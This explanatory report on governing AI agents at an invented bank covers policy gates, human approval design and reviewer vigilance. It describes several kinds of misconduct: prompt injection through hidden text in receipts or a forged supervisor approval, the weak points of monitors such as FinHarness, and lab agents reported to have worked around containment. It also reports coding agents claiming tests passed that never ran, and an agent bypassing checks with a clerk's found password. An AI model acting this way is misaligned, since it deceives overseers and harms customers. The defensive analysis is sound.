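These models are old and mostly small, and the best models of late 2026 would very likely make fewer mistakes, but I don't think that changes what a bank should do. Klisura and colleagues marked the answers with an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns in each question with the role's permissions. A bank could run that program as its policy check.

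Written instructions are still useful. An agent whose instructions state its limits will make fewer requests that the software blocks, and can tell a customer why her claim needs a clerk. Some rules, such as "be tactful with a bereaved customer", exist only as text because nobody can turn them into a comparison of numbers.

### Gates in financial decisions

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) compared the two kinds of limit on tasks harder than reading a database, such as deciding what to do about a suspicious loan. The researchers, both at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, generated 300 artificial cases, divided equally among credit approvals, fraud alerts, sanctions screening, money-laundering reviews and excessive exposure to one risk. Each case had a risk score, warning flags, an amount and a measure of how complete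 the file was. The model Llama 3.1 70B had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each case, and give its reasons.

The text-only version gave the model the policy as instructions, and the other version also used software to enforce parts of it. "Hard gates" decided clear cases regardless of what the model would have chosen. For example, they declined cases with both a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions flag, and deferred cases whose files were less than 15% complete. Other software sent back thinly argued answers and partly controlled which options the model could choose from.

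| Measure | Text only | With external enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 42% | 91% |
| Deferrals with no useful content | 27% | 7% |
| Decisions that changed when the case was reworded | 33% | 26% |
| Correct decisions after information was removed from the files | 33% | 39% |

The rise from 42% to 91% overstates the gates' effect because the researchers set the correct answers with a formula based on risk, flags and completeness, which is the same data the gates use. The gates also settled only 33% of the cases, so they can account for at most 33 of the 49 percentage points gained. The rest must have come from the other software.

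An empty deferral is one that tells the human reviewer nothing, such as a note that a case is complex and needs further review. The share of empty deferrals fell from 27% to 7%, but the text-only version produced so few deferrals that chance could explain the drop. The gates also issue a standard explanation that scores perfectly by definition. When the model wrote its own deferrals in the enforced version, about 41% were still empty. Software had taken over the clear cases, and the model itself had not become better at following the policy.

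The last two rows are more useful for a bank. The researchers reordered the fields of a case and softened the language about risk, but kept every number the same. A quarter of the decisions still changed in the version with gates, because the gates left two thirds of the cases to the model. Neither version did well when the researchers removed information from the files, and a gate that checks for a sanctions flag cannot act on one that is missing from the file.

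### Prompt injection

An attacker can exploit a model's sensitivity to wording. In prompt injection, the attacker places text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. The text can be in the user's own message (direct injection) or in something the agent reads while it works, such as an email, a web page or an invoice (indirect injection). The attack is possible because instructions and other text share the model's context, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

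The disputes agent reads text from the customer and the shop, who each have a stake in the outcome. A customer could attach a receipt that contains, in tiny white print, instructions for the agent to refund every payment on the card. A shop could reply with a message that contains a hidden instruction for the agent to recommend rejecting the claim.

Role limits considerably reduce the damage a customer's hidden line can do. If the agent obeys the line, it can refund at most $100 per payment and $200 in total before the case goes to a clerk. It has no tool for changing her credit limit and cannot open anyone else's file. If the same agent had the supervisor's role, it could release thousands of dollars by obeying the line.

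Technical limits do much less against the shop's version, because the agent needs no special permission to recommend a rejection and the dollar limits count only money that leaves the bank. The customer loses $84 she should have had back. The bank could detect such rejections by comparing rejection rates between shops or having clerks read a random sample of rejected claims.

*AC4A* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, notes that access control cannot directly prevent prompt injection, just as it cannot prevent phishing or certain programming errors in ordinary software, but that a secure system without it is hard to imagine. Access control limits what an attacker can gain from a successful attack, and other defences have to reduce how often attacks succeed.

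An attacker may also claim authority they lack, for example by writing that the team supervisor has already approved a $3,000 refund. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent research, points out that context can inform a decision without granting authority. The agent may treat the message as a reason to look for an approval, but only an approval that the supervisor entered in the bank's own system should release the money.

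Even careful masking of fields will let some injected text through. Guda and colleagues propose finding it afterwards with an audit test that compares the factors recorded for a decision with the factors the policy calls for. The test should catch an injection that pushes a decision away from the policy, but it will miss a forged delivery date that makes a false claim look valid, because the decision then follows the policy.

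### A monitor that adds up suspicion

Fixed rules miss attacks made up of permitted steps, so some designs add software that estimates how suspicious a request is. *FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents such software for financial agents. It scores each user message for signs such as urgency or a made-up approval code. It also scores each tool call before the call runs, checking for signs such as an attempt to pay before verifying anything. Each step receives the higher of the two scores.

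The system also adds up the scores of the last five steps. If the sum exceeds 1.0, a stronger and more expensive model reviews the next action; otherwise, a cheaper one does. In one attack, someone pressed for approval of a 20-million-yuan invoice for vague "consulting services". Each step scored only 0.22, but the fifth brought the sum to 1.10. A cheap reviewer that judged the steps one at a time let the attack through. With the running sum, the agent received the accumulated warnings and passed the case to a person.

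The reviewing model can block an action or, if its verdict is uncertain, add the warning signs to the agent's input so that the agent can reconsider. FinHarness sits outside the agent, but it is not a policy check in the strict sense because its verdict comes from a model, which can be wrong or manipulated.

Jia and colleagues tested it on FinVault, a benchmark with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests in areas such as mortgages, insurance and securities. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, and its basic instructions already told it to comply with financial rules.

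| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| Eight further safety principles in the instructions | 28.0% | 38.3% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness, always with the stronger reviewer | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| An adapted version of GuardAgent, another safety system | 2.8% | 8.4% |

Better instructions did help: 30 attacks succeeded instead of 41. FinHarness reduced the number to 16 and cost only two legitimate approvals, 42 instead of 44. GuardAgent stopped nearly everything, including most honest customers. (Jia and colleagues had to modify it to run on the benchmark, so the original might do better.)

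The small loss of approvals is only limited reassurance, because the agent approved few legitimate requests even without FinHarness, leaving 63 of the 107 unapproved. If the invented bank's agent did as badly on 1,000 genuine claims, about 600 customers would not get approval. That might be acceptable if a clerk handled every unapproved case, since the agent would still clear about four in ten, but it would be poor service if the agent refused those customers. FinHarness reduced this agent's approvals only slightly, but the benchmark does not measure how much it would reduce those of an agent that worked well.

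A 15% success rate per attempt also understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If ten attempts each have an independent 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. A bank might accept that risk where each success is worth $100 and a cap limits the total, but it could not for transfers of $2 million.

FinHarness's protection also varied by type of attack. On a larger set of 856 attacks, it let through 7% of those that used fabricated documents, while the cheap step-by-step reviewer let through 32%. But FinHarness let through 25% of direct injections and the reviewer only 8%, a difference of four cases out of 24. Jia and colleagues ran each case once and did not test an attacker who knew the scoring rules.

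When a bank builds such a system, it matters whether the reviewer runs before or after each tool call. Jia and colleagues tested the stronger reviewer by itself in each position. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time when it ran before the call and 38.3% of the time when it ran afterwards. The second rate was the same as with no reviewer, because the action had already happened.

A published filter for detecting prompt injection flagged none of the 311 steps in the attack cases. It had been trained to recognise phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", but these attackers forged documents and posed as people in authority.

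### Five conditions for an auditable agent

The experiments so far used invented cases. Guda and colleagues drew on their live identity-checking system to set out five "runtime control invariants", conditions that must hold in every case.

| Condition | At the invented bank | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case-bound continuity | Every lookup, model call and refund carries the dispute's case number | An action by a route that skips the check |
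| Least-privilege tool access | The agent can use only the tools its role and task allow | A permitted refund for a bad reason |
| Current-policy grounding | The agent applies the refund policy in force today | A policy that staff wrongly marked as approved |
| Redaction before inference | The model receives selected fields, without personal details | An instruction planted in a permitted field |
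| Reconstructable decision | An auditor can recover the tools, policy and reasons from the case number alone | A wrong decision with perfect records |

Guda and colleagues prove that software can decide from a case's log whether all five conditions held, and send the case to a person if any did not. The proof assumes that every tool call and model call passes through the checks, that the log contains every field the conditions refer to, that nobody alters it afterwards, and that the lists of permissions and approved policies are correct. Guda and colleagues consider the first assumption the most likely to fail in practice, for example when a script calls a tool directly.

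Their evidence from production is weaker than the proof. The operational records are confidential, their published code runs on artificial data, and they did not measure how often attacks succeed. Their account of what went wrong is the most credible part, since consultants have little reason to publicize their own failures.

In one failure, the compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agent kept requiring it because nobody had yet signed off the new policy. The bank's monitoring did not detect the problem, which internal audit found later. Guda and colleagues now suggest treating an unsigned update as a warning and sending the affected cases to a person until someone has signed it.

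The second problem was that the tools had no place for a case number, so nobody could match the logs to decisions, and engineers had to change and retest every tool. The third was a limit of the product itself. About one in nine applicants lacked either a working phone number or a working email address and could not use the automated process. None of the three problems involved an attacker, so a bank that tested its agent only against hackers would have missed them all.

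### How permissions grow

The second condition, least privilege, tends to weaken over time even if the bank meets it at launch. For example, in the year after launch, an engineer might give the disputes agent access to customers' addresses for a single mailing. A software update might then add a tool that can close a card. Later, the bank might reuse the agent's role for a second agent that handles loan complaints, adding access to loan files to that role. Each change would have a sensible reason, but nobody would reverse it, because removing a permission might break something and leaving it in place causes no visible trouble.

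Some agents have too much access from the first day. Guda and colleagues found that the firm's identity system had no procedure for limiting a login to one agent's task, so engineers used general-purpose service accounts (logins for software) with far more rights than any task required. Access reviews later found permissions that no role justified. The firm had to explain this control failure to its auditors, although no one had misused the permissions.

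Firms usually remove unneeded permissions through access reviews. At set intervals, the agent's manager receives a list of its permissions and has to justify each one, and those without a justification lapse. Reviews of staff often become a formality, because a manager with 30 people and 900 permissions to confirm will tend to approve them all. Agents are easier to review because the log shows every tool call, so the reviewer can see, for example, that an agent has not used a particular permission since March. The bank can also remove a permission from a test copy of the agent, rerun last month's cases, and see what fails.

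A log of which permissions an agent uses doesn't show which ones it needs. If an agent handling card disputes opens loan files in 3% of cases simply because it can, the log makes an unnecessary permission look necessary. A rarely used permission may also be needed once a year, when the bank closes its books. The reviewer therefore has to ask what the task requires and treat the log as evidence. When a permission is needed only for a limited time, setting an expiry date is simpler than reviewing it later.

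Reassessing controls at fixed intervals is too slow for some changes. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA told Daly that firms should reassess controls after such changes, and he would scale the reassessment to the risk. A new greeting in the agent's letters might need only a quick look, but the tool that closes cards should have gone through the same process as a new agent.

### Banks tighten their controls

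During 2026, agents at AI laboratories worked around restrictions meant to contain them. US banks were already worried about outside agents that customers had let into their accounts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that most banks had allowed such agents read-only access, the lowest tier, or were moving towards it. Some banks were also planning how to restore customers' access to their accounts quickly after a serious incident.

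Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that by November several large and mid-sized banks, concerned about their own agents, had set up internal teams to examine their systems and then limited what in-house agents could do. The banks separated agents from critical systems, restricted their logins, and capped how long they could run. They also added agents to the identity and access programmes that already cover staff, and separated test systems from those that run the bank.

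The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), which summarises the Reuters report, adds that no bank had suffered such an incident. Banks were studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's login. They were also reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it has started.

The reports rely on unnamed sources and give no figures, so they are better evidence of what banks fear than of how well the measures work. A refund limit guards against an agent that makes mistakes or follows a planted instruction. Keeping passwords and activity records out of an agent's reach guards against one that gets around the limit or changes the evidence. The invented bank's policy check works only if every payment passes through it. An agent that finds a clerk's password in an old email could bypass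 the check, and the log would show a payment by the clerk.

Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist and former OCC official quoted in the same summary, says that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing did not reveal. This is a good argument for a kill switch, but the bank must be able to keep operating after it shuts an agent off. Some banks are testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews for this reason. If the disputes agent stops and a clerk needs 15 minutes for each case, 1,000 cases a day would take 250 hours of work, or more than 30 clerks on eight-hour shifts.

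## Human approval of an agent's action

A policy check can stop a refund that exceeds a limit, but it cannot detect whether the customer is lying, so the invented bank has people make that judgement for larger refunds. The disputes agent pays about 700 small refunds a day by itself, and a clerk approves each of the 250 between $100 and $5,000. Suppose the bank also requires two reviewers for each of the 50 above $5,000.

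### What counts as approval

Approval means that a named person with authority accepts a specified action, on stated evidence, before it takes effect. Anything missing one of these parts is weaker than approval. A click from a shared login doesn't show who accepted the action. A supervisor who agrees in the morning to "whatever the agent proposes today" has not accepted a specified action. If a clerk saw only an amount and a button, nobody can tell later whether her decision was reasonable.

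Firms also have other ways to involve people, which differ mainly in how late they come:

| Control | When a person gets involved | Errors it can still prevent or undo |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the action | Any error the reviewer notices |
| Notification | When a message arrives, usually after the action | Reversible errors, if someone reads the message in time |
| Sampling afterwards | Days or weeks later, for some cases | Reversible errors in those cases, and repeats of any fault they reveal |
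| Live monitoring | While the agent works | The rest of a faulty run, but not payments that have gone out |
| Stop control | Once someone notices a problem | Actions the agent has not finished |

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) divides actions into reversible, compensable and irreversible ones. At the bank, blocking a card is reversible. A mistaken $3,000 refund is compensable, because the bank can try to recover the money and apologise. Sending a letter that reveals a confidential report is irreversible, so reviewing a sample of sent letters can protect only future customers.

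### From request to record

Suppose the agent proposes a $3,000 refund for a sofa that never arrived.

1. The agent's request gives the amount, the card to credit, the disputed payment and the reason, and lists the supporting records. Software saves a copy that the agent cannot change.
2. Software sends the request to a clerk who may approve $3,000, did not start the case, and is cleared to read every record the agent used.
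3. The clerk's screen shows the exact action and the evidence.
4. She approves, rejects or amends the refund, asks for more evidence, or escalates the case. If she reduces the amount to $2,800, her approval covers only the amended refund.
5. The payment software confirms that the action matches her approval and that the approval is still valid. It then pays once.
6. The log keeps the action, the records as she saw them, her name and authority, the refund policy in force, the time, and the result of the payment.

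On the Zafin platform that Daya and colleagues describe, rejected work can go back to the agent for another attempt. With refunds, the agent could resubmit the same weak claim with a better-written reason until a clerk accepts it. The bank should send each new attempt to the clerk who rejected the last one and show her what has changed in the evidence.

### Approvals that go out of date

Bhadane and colleagues give the example of an insurer's agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800. Before the insurer pays, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, an amount that requires senior review. The first approval was valid, but the insurer should no longer act on it.

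The action can also change. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that an agent usually builds an action in stages, so an approval may cover an earlier version than the one that finally runs. Between approval and execution, evidence can also expire, or the firm can replace its policy. For example, a clerk might approve the sofa refund at 10:00, and the shop might refund the customer itself at 10:20. If the bank still pays at 10:30, the customer gets her money twice, even though the bank's refund matches what the clerk approved.

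Bhadane and colleagues therefore separate the approval from the permission to execute. The permission lasts only while the facts behind the approval stay the same, and software checks the permission again just before the action. If the estimate rises to $7,200 and then returns to $4,800, the old permission remains cancelled and the system has to decide again.

The firm has to choose which changes cancel an approval. In a test with five cases and many irrelevant events, cancelling approval after any change caused 74 new decisions and five needless cancellations. Tracking only the relevant facts caused none. But if the firm leaves a relevant fact off its list, an approval will stay in force after that fact changes. For refunds, the list should include at least the amount, the destination, the shop's reply, any other refund for the same payment, and the version of the refund policy.

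Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 cases they had written themselves, in which 15 approvals became invalid before the action was complete. The software held 14 of these actions in time. In the other case, the facts changed after the action had started, so the firm had to compensate for its effects. A comparison system necessarily let all 15 through because it never rechecked approvals. The test is more useful for showing how much human review the design adds. The number of actions sent to a person rose from 5 to 14 out of 43.

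Even a current approval doesn't guarantee that the system does only what the reviewer accepted. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an approved change that marks an invoice as paid and triggers a database rule, which creates a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, makes the change provisionally, compares everything that changed with what the approval allows, and makes it permanent only if the two match. In tests on 12 business tasks, it rejected all 39 combinations of task and planted fault, each tried three times, and accepted every correct run.

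A payment to another bank is harder because the sender cannot make it provisionally and, if the reply is lost, does not know whether the payment went through. To avoid paying twice, EffectMatch makes each approval usable only once, even after a crash. When the result is uncertain, the system stops the later steps until someone finds out what happened.

### Guarded Commits

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) builds these ideas into the step that performs the action. It starts with a problem in software development. When a programmer approved a change on a website, she usually made it with her own login, so the person who approved the change also had the power to make it. An agent may instead hold the login while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can act whether or not that person approves.

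In their design, a small program called an adapter holds the login, and the agent can only ask it to act. Approvals go into a ledger, a record to which software can add entries but which it cannot rewrite. Each entry includes a hash of the approved item, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents do. The adapter acts only if four conditions hold:

| Condition | What it would prevent at the bank |
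|---|---|
| The agent's actual route to the action included the required approval | A refund labelled "duplicate charge" that reaches the payment system by a path with no clerk |
| The decision used the policy and ledger that software fixed at the start | Someone changing the refund rules halfway through a case |
| The item is identical to the one in the approval, including any edits | A new account number added after the clerk's decision |
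| Any reused or automatic decision meets its own rules and gets a new entry | Last month's approval releasing a refund in different circumstances |

The researchers tested the first condition on 999 artificial workflow plans. Some were sound, while others had no approval step, the wrong kind, or one that covered only some routes. The software classified all of them correctly. The researchers also converted 271,035 records of human decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions into their format. The software reproduced the approved item's hash in all 252,386 records that included the item.

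The study then tested whether earlier decisions could replace new reviews. For code, reusing decisions in matching cases avoided only 0.9% of reviews. For writing suggestions, it avoided 72%, but in 38% of those cases the person had decided differently from the earlier decision. A separate rule let short, apparently low-risk translations skip review, and people had made a different decision in about 63% of the additional cases that skipped review. Different decisions are not necessarily errors, especially in matters of taste, but a bank that wants to skip reviews of "similar" disputes should first test how often clerks decide such cases the same way.

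Bindschaedler and colleagues say the tests do not measure whether an agent could get around the adapter or obtain its login. They did not run a live system or compare the design with approval tools already in use. The public records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so they used invented credentials to test the authority check. The design also excludes approvals by more than one person, so the bank would have to extend it for refunds above $5,000. A valid ledger entry does not show that the reviewer made the right decision.

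### What the reviewer sees

An agent's own summary is the easiest thing to show a reviewer, but it can be a poor guide to what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omissions are unavoidable because a typical session has 59 actions, but some agents also claimed results without doing the necessary work. One reported that all tests had passed, although its log contained no test runs. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan.

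The disputes agent takes far fewer steps, so its reports may be more complete, but a summary can also distort the evidence. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent summarises three separate exceptions to the underwriting rules as "one material issue", and a junior underwriter approves the insurance application on that basis. Their design records facts, the agent's statements and people's decisions separately, so that a summary cannot replace the facts. Tiwari's (2026) prototype for lenders, described in *CredWise*, similarly shows a default prediction, the relevant policy and the supporting data separately.

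Giving the reviewer all the records does not solve the problem either. *HANSEL* (2026) notes that when an agent's sources and its list of actions appear separately, reviewers have to work out which source supports which claim. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tried to make this easier by redesigning the screen around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster with the new screen, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the old screen.

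*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI system's work help a reviewer. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. The study focused on 280 sentences about which a fact-checking model was least confident. Without help, people were right 71.3% of the time when the fact-checking model was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Search results and quoted evidence raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%, though the second increase could be due to chance. Adding the fact-checking model's reasoning and verdict raised the first figure to 86%, but when that model was wrong, people did significantly worse than without help.

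*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern in decisions about tutoring. People were more likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions when it gave written reasoning, whereas highlighting the relevant passage had no clear effect. For the sofa refund, this is a reason to show the delivery record and the shop's reply with the important lines marked, and to hide the agent's argument until the reviewer clicks a button to see it.

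The benefit may not last. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practised participants, the evidence no longer measurably helped, and showing the model's full output with its confidence made people less accurate. Disputes clerks get plenty of practice, so the bank would have to test its screen on its own clerks and repeat the test later.

The screen could also show reasons to reject the proposal. Jain and colleagues tried showing people two AI arguments, one for each answer. This kept people from trusting the model too much but didn't help them when the model was right, perhaps because they ignored both arguments. A short list of contrary facts might work better. In the sofa example, ordinary software could list a missing reply from the shop, two earlier disputes by the customer, or a courier's record of a signature.

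### Whether to judge before seeing the proposal

The order in which people see information also matters. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people assessed products using customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary had more influence when people saw it first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the summary had affected them. Assessing products is not much like approving refunds, but the result gives the bank a reason to put source records above the agent's recommendation.

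A stricter method hides the recommendation until the clerk has recorded her own decision. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overreliance on AI. It suits dual review particularly well, because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may just confirm it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on hospital medication, reports observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Checks in which the first nurse had influenced the second did not significantly reduce errors.

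For refunds above $5,000, both reviewers should decide from the records before either sees the other's answer or the agent's proposal. Suppose each catches 60% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated. Both then miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so together they catch 84%. If the second reviewer merely repeats the first one's decision, they still catch 60%, at twice the cost. Letting either reviewer stop a refund also stops more valid refunds. If each wrongly rejects 5% of them, the pair stops nearly 10%.

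### How much work approval takes

Every rate in this calculation is an assumption. If a clerk spends 4 minutes on each of the 250 medium-sized refunds, reviewing them takes about 17 hours a day. If two reviewers each spend 12 minutes on every one of the 50 large refunds, those take another 20 hours of staff time. Under the bank's rules, only the team supervisor can approve refunds above $5,000. Even if she is only one of the two reviewers, she has 10 hours of reviews a day, so the bank needs at least one more person with her authority.

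A small increase in the time per case can leave clerks unable to keep up. Suppose three clerks each have 6 hours a day for medium-sized refunds, a total of 18 hours. At 4 minutes a case, they can just keep up. At 5 minutes, the work takes nearly 21 hours, and the queue grows by 34 cases a day. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of this trade-off, in which spending more time checking one AI draft makes other cases wait longer. If clerks took 7 minutes to judge a case before seeing the agent's proposal, doing this for every medium-sized refund would take 29 hours. Doing it for a random 25 would add only 75 minutes, and would show the bank how often clerks disagree with the agent when its answer has not influenced them.

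Agents with similar overall accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A system whose errors are easy to identify in advance needs fewer reviews, so a bank comparing agents should ask about this as well as the error rate.

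### How many errors reviewers catch

Suppose 2% of the 250 medium-sized refund proposals are wrong, and clerks reject 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the good ones. They reject 3 of the 5 wrong proposals and approve the other 2. They also reject about 12 of the 245 good proposals, so only 3 of their about 15 rejections are correct.

In general, if p is the share of proposals that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that clerks catch, and f the share of good ones they reject, then

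share of rejections that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Good proposals so outnumber bad ones that even a small f, the rate at which clerks reject good proposals, produces more rejections than the agent's errors do. The bank should therefore review a clerk's rejection before treating it as final. Reviewing all 15 rejections would take 3 hours, at an assumed 12 minutes each, and could correct the decision for most of the 12 customers whose good proposals were rejected.

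The assumed rates may be too generous. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. At those rates, the clerks would catch about 2 errors a day and stop 24 or 25 good refunds. But *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people reviewing debt cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes.

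A clerk's accuracy could easily mislead a manager. With the original assumptions, careful clerks make the right decision in 94% of cases, but a clerk who approved everything unread would be right in 98%, because the agent is right that often. The bank needs to measure separately how many errors clerks catch and how many good refunds they stop.

### When the agent improves

Now suppose the bank installs a better agent that makes half as many errors. The second column of the table keeps the clerks' behaviour the same, while the third assumes that they become more reluctant to reject a proposal:

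| Per day, 250 proposals | 2% wrong | 1% wrong | 1% wrong, clerks more reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Errors caught | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Errors approved | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good refunds stopped | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Correct share of rejections | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Review hours per error caught | 6 | 11 | 17 |

If the clerks review proposals as they did before, half as many errors get through, but only one rejection in nine is correct. Each of the three clerks now receives about 83 proposals a day, of which fewer than one is wrong. Careful reading usually confirms the agent's proposal, which makes it harder to keep reading carefully.

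The third column is based on research into how people search for rare things. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications on visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one, though their ability to tell targets from other objects did not clearly change. In earlier experiments, making targets rare could raise the share people missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%. If clerks respond the same way and their catch rate falls from 60% to 40%, the standard model of such decisions implies that they also reject only about 1.6% of good refunds. Fewer honest customers have to wait, but halving the agent's errors reduces the number clerks approve by only a quarter.

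Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with large effects were more likely to be published, and reading a dispute file differs from scanning an image. Checking whether two photographs show the same person is closer to banking work. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment in which people missed a quarter of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of them when only 10% were.

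Paying clerks to stay alert may not fully solve this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites Bastani and Cachon's analysis, in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate, and adds that even motivated reviewers have limited capacity. AI reviewers can also check less. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial briefs by looking up to nine figures. In 96% of reviews it looked up either all nine or none, and it switched between the two when the error rate was between 2% and 5%. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts had errors, although 30% did, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief. A bank that tells an AI checker how reliable the disputes agent is may therefore get fewer checks.

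Mixing known errors into the approval queue may help reviewers catch real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. Adding displays that always contained a T, and showing students the answer afterwards, made them better at finding it in the real displays. When there were two possible targets, students improved mainly at finding the one that appeared more often in the added displays.

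The bank could add 10 wrong proposals a day to the 250 real ones, using software that can never pay them. If 2% of the real proposals are wrong, this would raise the share of wrong proposals to nearly 6%. Checking the added proposals would take 40 minutes of clerks' time a day. After a month, the bank would have about 200 test cases from which to estimate its clerks' catch rate, replacing the assumed 60%. The planted errors should include forged receipts, altered account numbers and shops with similar names, because practice with one kind may not help with another. The estimate would not cover kinds of fraud that nobody at the bank has thought of.

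## Meaningful human control and what regulators ask for

A bank can plant errors to measure how many bad refunds its clerks catch. But a clerk who judges every case well may still have no say in how fast cases arrive, what evidence the agent collects, or what all the refunds add up to. Controlling the agent therefore takes more than reviewing its work accurately. This broader control is often called "meaningful human control", and clicking "approve" may not provide it. The term became prominent in debates about weapons, and financial regulators now use a similar idea with a different test.

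### Tracking and tracing

In the 2010s, campaigners and some governments called for meaningful human control over weapons that choose their own targets, but they had no agreed definition. Two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that the person has made her own. Their version for machines has two conditions:

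- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

The bank can test tracking by changing one detail of a case at a time. The agent's proposal should change if a courier's record shows that the customer signed for her sofa, but not if she describes the same missing sofa in clumsier English. The Santander researchers' system failed this test in the cases where rewording alone changed its decision, and a hurried reviewer's approval would not have fixed that.

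Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A $60 refund that nobody reviews can be under meaningful control if the limits reflect what the bank cares about and the supervisor understands how the agent goes wrong. A clerk's approval may not put a $3,000 refund under meaningful control if the clerk cannot follow the file and nobody else understands the agent.

The definition doesn't specify whose reasons count. The bank wants low losses, the customer wants her money, and the shop wants to keep what it earned. An agent that rejected every claim that was expensive to investigate would serve the bank's interest in saving money but ignore the bank's moral reasons to treat customers fairly. Someone still has to decide how to weigh these reasons. Tracking is also a matter of degree, so an examiner cannot assess it with a yes-or-no check.

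### Ability, authority and incentive

The Financial Stability Board has a more practical test. Its June 2026 draft calls oversight meaningful if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A reviewer can lack any one of these:

- A new clerk who does not understand the shop's delivery records lacks ability. So does an expert with 20 seconds per case.
- A clerk who can add a comment but cannot stop the refund lacks authority.
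- A clerk whose bonus depends on the number of cases she closes lacks incentive. If an approval takes 4 minutes and a rejection takes 16 because she has to write it up, each rejection costs her three other cases.

To correct the incentive, the draft suggests performance measures that reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions. It also asks firms to assess whether the oversight works. A firm that buys an AI system should find out how far the supplier designed it for human oversight and what oversight the supplier provides when releasing a new version.

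The Board's test is easier to apply than the philosophers' because a manager can check a clerk's training, powers and pay. But it covers the people who oversee the system, whereas tracking concerns how the whole system behaves. A bank could have capable, well-motivated reviewers with enough authority on every case and still produce results that none of them would have chosen.

### Answering for a decision one could not change

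Control is different from accountability, which is the duty to answer for what happened. Suppose the supplier of the disputes agent's model installs a new version on a Friday night, and it accepts a kind of forged receipt that the old one rejected. By Monday morning, the agent has paid $60,000 on false claims, all within its limits. As the named manager, the head of the disputes desk has to explain the loss, even though she was asleep when the agent paid most of it.

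It is fair to hold her accountable if she could have prevented the loss earlier, for instance by refusing any new version that the bank had not tested. If the technology department accepts updates without asking her, she answers for decisions she had no power to change. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, this manager takes the blame and so protects the organisation and its supplier.

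British law partly connects the two. The FCA can penalise a senior manager for a breach in her area only if she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Not understanding the software is unlikely to excuse her. According to the law firm CMS's *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services*, the regulator does not accept complexity as a defence for failures. A reasonable step might therefore be to keep an agent out of use until someone at the bank can explain how it behaves.

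The supplier's engineers, by contrast, controlled the change that caused the loss but may not answer to any financial regulator. CMS notes that the Mills Review questions whether the senior managers regime can deal with chains of accountability between financial firms and model developers. In the meantime, the bank can protect its manager by giving her the power to refuse updates, lower the agent's limits and stop it.

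### Do tiers keep people in control?

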